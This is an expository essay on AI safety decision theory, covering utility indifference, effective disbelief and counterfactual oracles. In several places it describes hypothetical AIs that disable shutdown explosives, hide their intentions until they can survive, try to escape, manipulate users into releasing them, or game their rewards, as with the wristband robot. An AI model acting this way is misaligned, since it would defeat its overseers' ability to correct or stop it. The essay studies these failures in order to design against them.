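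*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the study of regret to hypotheses that are sets of distributions. One kind of hypothesis in the paper has a single recommended action for each state and a minimum for a combination of that action's expected reward and the state it leads to. It places no constraint on the reward or next state for any other action. An agent can therefore have a useful hypothesis about the actions it takes without assuming anything about the ones it doesn't. Research on this kind of learning has continued in 2026 with Kosoy's conference paper *Ambiguous Online Learning* and with *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), which studies how much computing power such learning needs.

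*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) presents the first working implementation, for simple problems without changing states. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%. This is the right threshold, but it is weak evidence for the theory, because the programmers gave the agent the payoffs, the accuracy and the way the forecast depends on its policy. The agent had nothing to learn and only had to compare the expected payoffs at accuracy α, which are 10α dollars for one-boxing and 11 − 10α dollars for two-boxing.

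Another of their experiments shows more about what an agent can lose by planning for the worst. An agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which pays out more often. In risky worlds, the better machine also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%, compared with 65% for a Bayesian agent that wrongly thought only 1% of worlds were risky. A Bayesian agent with the right probability did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right probability, because it avoided the better machine even though that machine was nearly always harmless. Aryal and colleagues also note that their regret bounds are still linear, so the bounds don't guarantee that the agent's average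 shortfall will shrink with experience.

### Estimates that hold up when tested

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) leaves the rewards of untaken options undefined. Its agent faces a sequence of decisions. Each time, the agent chooses an option, estimates that option's reward as a number between 0 and 1, and then receives a reward.

They have another reason for this besides the difficulty of defining such rewards. Suppose option a₀ always pays 1/2, while option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything, including its own choice, could not choose the better option, because whichever option it chose, the other would be worth more.

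Instead of comparing real rewards with imaginary ones, Oesterheld and colleagues judge the agent by its record. They consider a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward in every round. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the recommended option. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total of rewards minus promises in those tests falls without limit.

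The hypothesis "take a₀ and get 1/2" is correct every time the agent tests it, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some point on, the agent's estimate must be at least 1/2. Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it must also receive at least 1/2 on average, which it can do only by taking a₀ nearly all the time. The hypothesis "take a₁ and get 1" fails every test, so the agent can reject it.

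The same reasoning leads the agent to take the $10 bill, because the promise "take the $10 and get $10" holds whenever the agent tests it. The spurious claim that the $10 yields nothing has no effect, because the agent only has to respond to promises that are higher than its estimate. Similarly, the agent learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem, provided that one-boxing pays off whenever the agent does it, including in tests. The predictor therefore has to foresee the tests as well.

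Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, determines the agent's action, and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit. A hypothesis whose predictions are too high runs out of money and must save up before it can win again. With one of their suggested allowances, the first hypothesis on the list receives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, or about 14.4 over a million rounds. If that hypothesis is "take a₁ and get 1", each test costs it about 1/2 or more, so the agent takes a₁ only about thirty times in a million rounds. The procedure needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

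Many theories of learning instead ask an agent to minimise regret, measured against the reward the best option would have given in each round. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this can lower the agent's reward. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the rewards depend on p, the probability that the agent takes a₁. Option a₁ gives 1/4 + p/2, and a₂ gives p/4 more. An agent that always takes a₁ gets 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, since a₂ would have given 1. An agent that always takes a₂ gets only 1/4 but has no regret, because never taking a₁ reduces the reward for a₁ to 1/4 as well.

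Avoiding imaginary rewards has drawbacks. The conditions concern only the long run, so they don't determine what an agent should do in a decision it faces once. They also don't always determine what the agent eventually learns to do. Two such agents that repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma can learn to cooperate, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will. The agent also has to keep trying any option for which some hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects to get. If some hypothesis always predicts a high reward for driving off a cliff, the agent has to keep driving off the cliff, though less and less often. The theory can require this because it counts only the immediate reward of each decision and assumes there is always another round.

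## Changing what an agent values so that it acts as if an event were certain

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, posed a hard version of the problem of steering an agent with a false supposition. The designers correctly believe that some event X is almost impossible. They have to build an AI that acts as if X were almost certain, even though it is much more intelligent than they are and knows everything they know. The AI also has to react sensibly when X doesn't happen.

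Armstrong proposes making an agent act as if an event X were certain by changing its utility function so that its actions affect its utility only if X happens. The agent's beliefs stay accurate. Learning how unlikely X is gives it no reason to act differently, so the designers don't need to hide this from it. A false belief in X would be harder to maintain, because an agent that learns will come across evidence against X, and a more intelligent agent will find more of it.

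The walker with the umbrella shows how a change in values can imitate a change in beliefs. Rain has probability 0.6, and the walker takes the umbrella because taking it is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4. Suppose we want the walker to act as if the odds of dry weather were twice as high. Doubling the odds changes 0.4 to 0.6 into 0.8 to 0.6, which makes the probability of dry weather 4/7. Leaving the umbrella is then worth 4/7 × 10, or about 5.7, so the walker leaves it at home. We can get the same result by keeping the true probabilities and doubling every utility the walker gets in dry weather:

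- Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7
- Leave it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 20 = 8

*Utility vs Probability* shows that this works in general. The advantage of action a over action b is

P(X) × [u(a | X) − u(b | X)] + P(not X) × [u(a | not X) − u(b | not X)]

where u(a | X) is the expected utility of a if X happens. Doubling the odds of X and doubling the utilities in worlds where X happens both double the weight of the first bracket relative to the other. The two results differ only by a positive constant factor, which doesn't affect the agent's choice. Multiplying all the utilities in worlds without X by zero goes as far as possible in this direction, and the agent then acts as if X were certain.

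The method assumes that the agent can't affect whether X happens. For example, adding 100 to the utility of every dry-weather outcome makes no difference to a walker choosing whether to carry an umbrella, but it would give a walker who could control the weather a strong new reason to keep it dry.

### Indifference to an explosion

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) presents an early form of the idea. In its example, an AI's operators can blow it up if it turns against them. The explosives are little protection against a very capable AI, which would first disable them or stop the operator from setting them off. Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, so that it wouldn't try to prevent it.

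The detonator contains a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement. The outcome is nearly always 1, which sets off the explosives. Occasionally it is 0, and nothing happens. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to the measurement. Let U₁ be the AI's expected utility in those where the outcome is 1, and U₀ its expected utility in those where the outcome is 0. Armstrong replaces the AI's utility function u with a new function v:

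- If the outcome is 0, or the measurement never takes place, v = u.
- If the outcome is 1, v = u − U₁ + U₀.

The average of v over the worlds with outcome 1 is U₁ − U₁ + U₀ = U₀. The AI therefore expects the same utility from either outcome, whatever has happened up to that point. Armstrong proves that its decisions before the measurement don't depend on the probability of an explosion, so it acts as if the explosives were going to fail.

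In the discussion *What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?*, Armstrong gives the example of an AI that makes paperclips. If it misbehaves, it makes 1,000 before its operators try to blow it up, and would make 2 more if it survived. If it behaves, it makes 999 and then 2 more. It can also remove the explosives before misbehaving, but the removal itself reduces its output by half a paperclip on average.

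| | Ordinary AI | Indifferent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehave and leave the explosives | 1,000 | 1,002 |
| Misbehave and remove the explosives | 1,001.5 | 1,001.5 |
| Behave | 1,001 | 1,001 |

The ordinary AI removes the explosives, while the indifferent AI misbehaves openly and its operators blow it up. The indifferent AI does not seek the explosion, but it values being blown up exactly as much as what it would have got if the explosives had failed.

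The example is less reassuring if the operators have other ways to stop the AI. A critic in the discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation* pointed out that the AI would still hide its intentions until it could survive all of them. Armstrong accepted that ignoring the explosives might make little difference to the outcome, and said that the method probably had better uses. Another critic objected that designers who knew the utility function well enough to edit it could simply check whether it was dangerous. Armstrong answered that having a utility function is very different from knowing what outcomes it will lead to. This is a good answer because v corrects for U₁ and U₀ without anyone having to understand what makes them high or low. But someone still has to calculate them, which requires sorting possible worlds into the right groups. Armstrong conceded in his 2010 paper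 that the AI would be much better at this than people, but leaving it to the AI creates another risk.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, adapted the idea to make agents indifferent to changes in their own values, so that they neither resist nor encourage them. *AI caught by a module that counterfactually doesn’t exist* uses the same idea to test whether an AI is friendly. A module predicts whether the world's stock markets will keep functioning under the AI's plans, and switches the AI off if they won't. An unfriendly AI that took the module into account would keep the markets going, or something that technically counted as markets, to avoid being switched off. An unfriendly AI that acted as if the module had no effect wouldn't bother to preserve the markets, so the module would switch it off. The test works only as a final check, because designers who kept adjusting their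 AI until it passed would be selecting for AIs that preserve stock markets, and many of those AIs could be unfriendly.

### A signal in a noisy wire

Armstrong's more general design uses a signal travelling down a wire through a hot, noisy gas. The signal almost always arrives intact, but very rarely the random motion of the gas molecules replaces it with another signal. Armstrong calls this a thermodynamic miracle, and assumes that the agent can neither cause one nor make one more likely.

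The agent's utility is a constant c in every world where no miracle happens to this signal. In worlds where a miracle does happen, its utility is whatever the designers would ordinarily have chosen. The agent can't change its utility in worlds without a miracle, so it chooses its actions only for their effects in worlds with one, regardless of the value of c.

Suppose the wire leads to a helper AI that turns on if it receives a particular code of 100 binary digits, called "ON", and erases itself if it receives any other code. The agent knows that the designers send "ON". It also knows that a miracle would replace the code with 100 random digits, which have a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance (less than one in a million trillion trillion) of matching "ON". The agent is therefore almost certain that the helper will turn on, but it acts as if the helper almost certainly won't.

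Suppose a machine needs a repair worth 10. If the helper turns on, it will do the repair for free. Before the designers send the signal, the agent can buy tools for 2, which would let it do the repair itself with effort it counts as a further loss of 1.

| | Helper turns on | Helper erases itself |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the tools | 8 | 7 |
| Don't buy them | 10 | 0 |

An ordinary agent doesn't buy the tools, because it expects the helper to do the repair. Let ε be the probability of a miracle. Leaving out the constant, which is the same for both choices, Armstrong's agent values buying the tools at just over 7ε and not buying them at 10ε × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so it buys them.

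Then "ON" arrives, as the agent expected. The agent's actions now affect its utility only in worlds where noise erased "ON" and by coincidence wrote "ON" again. The helper is running in those worlds too, so the agent leaves the repair to the helper. The design thus meets the requirement that the agent react sensibly when the supposition turns out to be false. A miracle that rewrites the same signal leads to the same future as no miracle, so the agent can act as if a miracle happened and still be right about the helper.

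It may seem strange that the agent buys tools when it knows it will almost certainly change its plans. The probabilities explain why:

| What happens in the wire | Probability | Can the agent affect its utility? | Does it change its plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ON" arrives untouched | 1 − ε | No | Yes |
| Noise writes "ON" over "ON" | ε × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | Yes | Yes |
| Noise writes another code | ε × (1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰) | Yes | No |

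Nearly all the probability of a change of plans comes from worlds where the agent's utility is c whatever it does. Among the worlds where its choice matters, those in which the tools are useful outweigh the others by about 2¹⁰⁰ to one. Buying the tools therefore maximises the agent's expected utility, since wasting 2 in an ordinary world doesn't lower its utility. The agent can choose this way without being mistaken about what it will see.

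Designers can make an agent act on almost any supposition by connecting the wire to something else. For example, they could have it write each answer as if nobody would read it. They have to consider how people would react if the miracle really happened, because the agent will take that reaction into account. If the operators would notice that the helper had failed and replace it, the agent would plan for the replacement and might not buy the tools.

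### The same effect by computation

Armstrong also describes a version that needs no noise. A powerful predictor runs the agent's program to find the probability the agent assigns to each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible codes. It then sends the code the agent considers least likely, breaking ties alphabetically.

With two digits, there are four possible codes. If the agent gives 00 a probability of 40% and the others 20% each, the predictor sends 01. If the agent responds by raising the probability of 01, the predictor sends something else. The agent can give the code it will receive a probability of at most 25%, by considering all four equally likely. The predictor then sends 00. With 100 digits, the designers know that the code will be all zeros, but the agent can't give that code a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

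Armstrong prefers the physical version, because an agent might find a way around the computational restrictions or fail to spread its probabilities exactly equally. The computational version also lacks the main advantage of the noisy wire, which is that the agent's probabilities can all be correct. No probabilities the agent could choose in the computational version would be accurate, since the predictor always sends something the agent thought very unlikely.

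### When disbelief and indifference are equivalent

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, say an agent has effective disbelief in an event when it behaves as if the event could never happen. They prove that an agent with accurate beliefs can behave exactly like one that believes the event is impossible.

The agent makes observations and takes actions for a fixed number of turns. A full history h records all of them, and R(h) is the reward for that history. For an event Z, I(h) is the probability that Z happened, given h. It is 1 if h shows that Z happened, 0 if h shows that Z didn't happen, and between 0 and 1 if h doesn't determine whether Z happened.

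The theorem applies to events that the agent can't influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke call Z unriggable if, whatever has happened so far, the expected value of I is the same for every policy the agent could follow. The outcome of a fair coin toss is unriggable, but whether a customer has a wristband is riggable if the agent hands out the wristbands.

Consider an agent that wants to maximise R and believes Z to be impossible. It removes from each history the share of probability that involves Z, then rescales the rest. The value it gives to a policy π is

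D(π) = Σ R(h) × (1 − I(h)) × P(h | π) / P(not Z)

The sum is over full histories, and all the probabilities are conditional on what the agent has seen so far. P(not Z) doesn't depend on π, because Z is unriggable.

Now consider an agent with accurate beliefs that gets a constant c if Z happens and R otherwise. It values the policy at

V(π) = Σ [c × I(h) + R(h) × (1 − I(h))] × P(h | π)

The part with c adds up to c × P(Z). The rest is the sum in the first formula before the division by P(not Z), so

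V(π) = c × P(Z) + P(not Z) × D(π)

If P(not Z) is above zero, a policy that maximises D also maximises V, because c, P(Z) and P(not Z) are the same for every policy (Armstrong and O'Rourke's Theorem 13). To make an agent act as if X were certain, a designer defines Z as the event that X doesn't happen. In the noisy wire example, Z is the event that no miracle happens.

A bet on a fair coin makes the result concrete. Let Z be heads, and suppose someone offers the agent a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $1,000 on heads. An ordinary agent values the bet at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −$499.50 and declines. An agent that believes heads to be impossible values it at $1 and accepts. Take an agent with accurate beliefs and a constant of 7 for heads:

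- Accept: 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4
- Decline: 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.5

It accepts too, and would do so however large the loss on heads, so others could easily exploit it for money. It would also refuse to pay $1 on tails for the chance of $1 million on heads.

The equivalence fails if the agent can influence the coin. Suppose it has accepted the bet and can swap the fair coin for one that lands heads 90% of the time. It makes the swap because this raises its expected utility from 4 to 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4. An agent that believed heads was impossible would expect $1 from either coin, so it would have no reason to swap. If the constant c were 0 instead of 7, the agent with accurate beliefs would want to keep the fair coin. The value of c, which made no difference before, now determines which outcome the agent tries to make more likely.

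### The robot with the wristbands

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the danger of riggable events with a robot at a concert. Half the people who arrive are adults, and the rest are too young to drink. The robot sees whether each person looks like an adult, and appearance is accurate two thirds of the time. It can give the person a wristband, refuse one, or ask for ID and give a wristband only to an adult. In 1% of cases, a human then checks the person's ID and corrects any mistake. Later, the robot works at the bar.

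The designers reward it as follows:

- It loses 1 for asking for ID, because that annoys people.
- It loses 1 if a human finds that it got a wristband wrong.
- It gains 1 for serving a drink to someone with a wristband, and loses 1 for serving someone without.

Each job is sensible on its own. A robot with only the door job would give wristbands to people who look like adults, and a robot with only the bar job would serve people with wristbands. But a robot with both jobs can give people wristbands so that it has more customers to serve.

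Suppose it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults. It is wrong a third of the time, and a human catches 1% of these errors, so it loses 1/300 on average. Half the people end up with wristbands and buy drinks. Its expected reward per person is

1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300

or just under 0.5. Suppose instead that it gives a wristband to everyone. It is wrong half the time, and a human catches it in 1/200 of all cases. It then loses 1 and serves no drink. In the other 199/200 it sells a drink, so its expected reward is

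199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100

The robot gives wristbands to everyone, including children.

Effective disbelief fixes this. Let Z be the event that no human checks the person's ID. The robot can't influence the checks, so Z is unriggable. The designers count the original rewards only when a human checks, and otherwise set the reward to a constant zero. The robot now acts as if a human always checked.

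In the cases that count, the human puts every mistake right. Adults end up with wristbands and children don't, whatever the robot did at the door, so it sells drinks to half the people either way. Its choice affects only how often it loses 1:

| Policy at the door | Expected reward if a human checks |
|---|---|
| Give wristbands to those who look like adults | 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 |
| Give wristbands to everyone | 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 |
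| Always ask for ID | 1/2 − 1 = −1/2 |

Including the 99% of cases that contribute nothing divides all three figures by 100 but doesn't change their order. The robot goes back to judging people by their looks. It will still give a third of them the wrong wristband or wrongly refuse them one, because the repair removes its reason to cheat but doesn't make it better at guessing ages.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also repair the robot with an explicit counterfactual. They replace the event "this person has a wristband" with "this person would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for ID". Whether the new event is true depends only on the person's age, so the robot can't change it by handing out wristbands. The designers can evaluate the policy of always asking for ID even though the robot never follows it. But this repair doesn't let people control the robot by changing who has a wristband.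 If a human takes away someone's wristband, the robot treats that only as evidence of the person's age.

### Whether a false belief would do just as well

Theorem 13 creates a difficulty for Armstrong because, if disbelief and indifference lead to the same behaviour, it is hard to see why one should be safer than the other.

In the discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, one commenter suggested assigning probability zero to every world where the explosives go off and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. Armstrong replied that a very intelligent AI could work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and why. It would still prefer surviving to exploding, so it might try to restore its original probabilities. In uses of the method where the AI survives the event, it would also have to make sense of seeing something it had considered impossible.

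Another commenter on *Utility vs Probability* asked for one case where the two methods lead to different actions. Armstrong admitted that he had been wary of false beliefs partly because the proposals he had heard all seemed to fail. He then argued that changing one probability requires changing many related ones to match, while a change in utilities is automatically consistent. The commenter answered that doubling the probability of every world where X is true, then rescaling, also keeps everything consistent and is the same as observing evidence for X.

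The commenter is right about the ideal agents of the theorem, whose beliefs change only by conditioning and whose utility functions never change. The case for changing values must rest on agents that can examine and rewrite themselves. Such an agent has a general reason to correct false beliefs, since accurate ones usually help it get what it wants, but it usually has no such reason to change what it wants. A false belief might also distort the agent's other beliefs, which can stay accurate if its utility function is changed instead.

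Changing an agent's values can also fail if the agent modifies itself. Armstrong warned in 2010 that a self-improving AI might keep its indifference to the explosion but defeat the purpose, for example by placing more value on defecting in worlds where the measurement never happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke found a similar weakness in a related method, which gives an agent a one-off compensating reward when its designers switch it to a new goal. The agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the compensation from its own code. Designers who leave an agent's beliefs alone still have to make sure its utility function stays as they wrote it.

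### Events with no probability at all

The method works only if the favoured event X has some probability, however small. If X has probability zero, the agent gets the constant c whatever it does, so all its actions tie and its choice depends on how it breaks ties. An agent that conditioned on X would instead get 0/0, which is undefined. In the 2010 method, U₀ also becomes 0/0 if the AI works out that the measurement can't come out 0. Armstrong therefore recommends a quantum measurement, or perhaps a coin toss in a chaotic environment, rather than an event that only seems random to an agent with limited knowledge.

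An observation can also reduce an event's probability to zero or nearly zero. Suppose an agent that acts as if heads were impossible sees the coin land heads. If it is certain of what it saw, it has no reason to prefer any action. Otherwise, it acts on the remote possibility that it saw wrong and the coin landed tails. One critic cited this to argue that the method is no better than giving the agent a false belief, since an agent that believed heads was impossible would also conclude that its senses were faulty. The noisy wire avoids the problem because nothing the agent sees can rule out a miracle that wrote the same signal.

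Very small probabilities can also cause rounding problems, because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits. If c is 1 and a miracle has probability 10⁻²⁰, adding the miracle's contribution to c does not change the rounded total, so all the agent's options appear equal. Setting c to zero avoids this particular failure.

### Harm in the worlds that almost certainly exist

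A participant in the discussion of Armstrong's wire objected that the agent will almost certainly be living in a world without a miracle, yet would sacrifice anything there to do slightly better in a world with one. It would take an action that gained it 1 after a miracle and lost everyone else a million otherwise. The objector thought that an agent confined to a secure computer would presumably try to escape.

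Another participant replied that the design only shows what an AI would do if it held a certain false belief. If the AI can't affect the miracle or rewrite its own utility function, it behaves as the original AI would with the false belief. So an AI that tries to escape under the new utility function would also have tried to escape with the false belief.

The reply shows that the agent is no more dangerous than a believer in miracles, who may still be dangerous. Armstrong's agent gives no weight to the harm it does in the world it expects to live in, while an ordinary agent with accurate beliefs does weigh that harm. In the repair example, it wasted only the money it spent on some tools. Suppose it could instead take the helper apart for spare parts before the signal arrived. After a miracle, the helper would almost certainly have erased itself, so the agent would count almost nothing as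 lost and would take the helper apart, even though it knew the helper was about to turn on.

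## An oracle that answers as if nobody will read the answer

An oracle has fewer ways to do harm than an agent that can take machines apart, because it can only answer questions. But people act on its answers, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy may score higher by giving self-fulfilling ones.

Everitt and colleagues describe a question-answering system that predicts a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If enough people trust the system, its prediction may drive the company into bankruptcy, in which case the system gets full reward for being right.

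Predictions can change behaviour even when nothing rewards the predictor for it. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people did the same choice task five times. After each round they learned what an AI had predicted and how their choice had turned out. The AI's prediction method never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants chose differently over time. An oracle that learned from its own score could come to favour the predictions that people tend to fulfil.

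Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume more pessimistically that the oracle is so intelligent that at least one of its possible answers would get its users to release it. The oracle values release above everything else, so it will give that answer whatever the question. Designers could remove this incentive by always switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer, but then it would have no reason to give a useful answer either. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose the counterfactual oracle to solve this problem.

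### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Suppose someone asks the oracle about a quantity F, such as a company's profit, and it answers with a number o. With some small probability, an erasure event E occurs, in which nobody ever reads the answer.

- If there is no erasure, the designers shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards does anyone read the answer.
- If there is an erasure, an automated system waits for the true value of F, compares it with o and rewards the oracle accordingly.

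The reward comes from a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score to an oracle whose answer o is the expected value of F. The best-known example is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². If the profit is equally likely to be 0 or 10, an answer of 5 always loses 25 points. An answer of 10 loses nothing half the time and 100 points the other half, or 50 on average. In general, the expected squared error is the variance of F plus the squared distance between o and the expected value of F. The oracle can reduce only the second part, which is zero when o is the expected value.

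Armstrong and O'Rourke give a recipe for making other proper scoring rules. Take any smooth function g that curves upwards everywhere, with slope g′, and let

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o)

Choosing g(o) = o² gives S = 2oF − o², which equals F² − (F − o)². S differs from the negative squared error only by F², so the two rules lead to the same answer as long as the oracle can't affect F.

Let I be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle's reward is I · S(F, o). Writing 𝔼 for expected value, the oracle expects to get

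𝔼[I · S(F, o)] = P(E) · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E]

The oracle can't change P(E), so it picks the answer with the best expected score in the erased case. Because S is proper, that answer is the expected value of F given E. Nobody reads o when E happens, so o has no influence on F there:

𝔼[F | E, o] = 𝔼[F | E]

The oracle's best answer is therefore o = 𝔼[F | E], the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer, however small P(E) is. The oracle has effective disbelief in anyone reading its answer, meaning that it answers as if nobody will.

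The oracle now gains nothing from an answer that would persuade its users to release it. If people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever they do next. The reward can vary only when nobody reads the answer. An automated scoring system still receives it, so the design assumes that no answer can manipulate that system.

### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke also ran a small, early experiment to demonstrate the idea. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company i made a profit of 26 − i, so the first made 25 and the last made nothing. If investors and customers saw it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the network's prediction. The network learned only from episodes in which its prediction was erased.

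Its error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. A network that has learned the hidden profits perfectly will predict p for a company that makes 0.7p + 0.6p = 1.3p once the prediction is published. Over the 26 companies, the mean squared error for published predictions works out to about 19.

Consider a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a prediction:

| Prediction | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
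|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 6 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

The counterfactual oracle answers 6, and the company then earns 7.8. An oracle penalized for the squared error of its published predictions would instead look for a value that satisfies o = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o, and answer 10.5. That prediction is perfectly accurate, and it makes the company earn 75% more than it would have without a prediction.

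The other scoring rule does worse. With published predictions, F is 4.2 + 0.6o, so 2oF − o² becomes 8.4o + 0.2o². This grows with o, so the oracle would name the highest profit it could. Under both rules, the oracle answers 6 when nobody reads the answer, but a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honesty once the answer can change the outcome.

The experiment confirms the derivation in a simple case. It gives little evidence of how a very intelligent oracle would behave, because the simple network it used only fits profits to companies and could not plan a release.

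### Erasing the answer only in a model

In Everitt and colleagues' twin network for the counterfactual oracle, real-world events don't affect the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence them.

Training with real erasures has a slightly different effect. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) treats this training as switching at random between two modes. In one, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. In the other, nobody reads the answer and the reward depends on the outcome. The oracle would still gain by influencing the world in this second mode, but it has no way to do so.

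Holtman moves the erasures into the oracle's planning world, where people always see a blank screen. The oracle finds the answer that would best predict what happens to those people and shows it to its real users, whose answers are never erased.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures, which Holtman compares to exploration, give an oracle real examples of unread answers to learn from. Holtman's oracle has no such examples, but he suggests it could learn from times when people asked it something else, because people learn no more about the current question from an answer to an unrelated one than from a blank screen. In the company example, the oracle could learn a firm's hidden profit from periods when it made predictions only about other firms. This works if those predictions didn't lead investors to move money into or out of the firm, and if a blank screen wouldn't cause a reaction of its own,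 such as a rush for advice elsewhere.

### Limits of the design

The automated system must be able to score an answer that nobody has read. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, someone asks the oracle whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if somebody tests the treatment even after the answer has been erased unread.

This rules out questions such as which of several research projects to fund, if the users would fund a project only because the oracle had picked it. For these, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose the low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. The users could fund the project it picks along with one chosen at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its pick turns out. The list keeps the oracle from writing a manipulative message, but people read the answer before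 the oracle gets its reward, so the answer can still be self-fulfilling. Combining lists is also risky, because even if 5-bit messages are safe, two such oracles could together produce a dangerous 10-bit message.

A second oracle can spoil the counterfactual design. Suppose that whenever an erasure hides the first oracle's prediction, investors ask a second oracle, which predicts 6. After they read it, the company earns 7.8, so the first oracle learns to predict 7.8. If each oracle is the other's backup, each learns from periods when investors were reading the other's predictions. If we ignore the rare cases in which both predictions disappear, both oracles' predictions climb to 10.5, the self-fulfilling answer, even though neither oracle is ever rewarded for a prediction that people read.

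Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is never to ask the question again after an erasure. One organisation could follow that rule, but it would be hard to enforce if several companies sold access to oracles. Holtman's design has the same weakness if the people in the planning world would respond to a blank screen by consulting another oracle.

Feedback is also rare. If one episode in a thousand has an erasure, it takes about a million episodes to collect a thousand scored ones, and making erasures more frequent hides more answers from people who want them. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that users can ask many questions in one episode and add up the scores, so a single erasure can provide a lot of feedback. Scoring still has to wait for the outcome, so a prediction about the climate in a hundred years can't be scored for a hundred years.

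The remaining limit is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. For warnings, this is what people want. If an oracle predicts that a flood will destroy a hundred houses, and the town responds by building a barrier and loses none, the prediction was useful because it helped prevent the damage. Holtman observes that predictions of risks ought to be self-negating in this way. But an investor who wants to know what the company will earn needs the figure 7.8, and the oracle gives 6. She could correct the figure if she knew how the market reacts to predictions, but that may be as hard to work out as the profit.

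Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions mainly because the oracle's answer assumes that nobody will read it, and anyone who reads it knows that assumption is false. People consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do.

### Answers that remain true after people read them

The alternative is to ask for a prediction that takes its own effects into account. Such a prediction is a fixed point: announcing it leads to the outcome it describes, as 10.5 does for the company. Rewarding accuracy does not reliably produce one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that, for every strictly proper scoring rule (one that only the honest answer maximises), there are situations where the best-scoring prediction is not a fixed point, even though exactly one fixed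 point exists.

This can go badly. Suppose, for example, that a bank's chance of failing is 10% plus 0.8 times the chance an oracle announces, because worried customers withdraw their money. The oracle's loss is the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives.

| Announced chance of failure | Actual chance | Expected loss |
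|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only accurate announcement, 50%, has the worst expected score. The oracle scores better by announcing an inaccurate probability that makes the bank's fate easier to predict, and it has no preference between nearly saving the bank and nearly ruining it. The 2023 paper also develops scoring rules for yes-or-no predictions that can make the gap between the best-scoring prediction and a fixed point arbitrarily small. Even then, the oracle would be announcing a 50% risk that its announcement partly caused.

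*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without having goals of its own. Users can ask it how likely an event is on the assumption that its output has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. For this, the proposal cites *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues. Nobody has to actually erase any answers, but if the assumption contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined. A second copy of the system estimates whether showing people the answer would do harm. This check may stop a harmful answer from reaching anyone, but it doesn't make the answer more accurate.

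Work on Scientist AI in 2026 supposes instead that people do read the answer. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe training a system to estimate how likely an event would be if it gave the answer q, for many values of q, whatever it would really have said. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, treat giving the answer as an intervention in Pearl's sense, so supposing a different answer doesn't change the system's estimates of the past. A consistent answer to the question "how likely is y, given x?" satisfies

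q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

where Q is the system's estimate. For the bank, the only solution is 50%.

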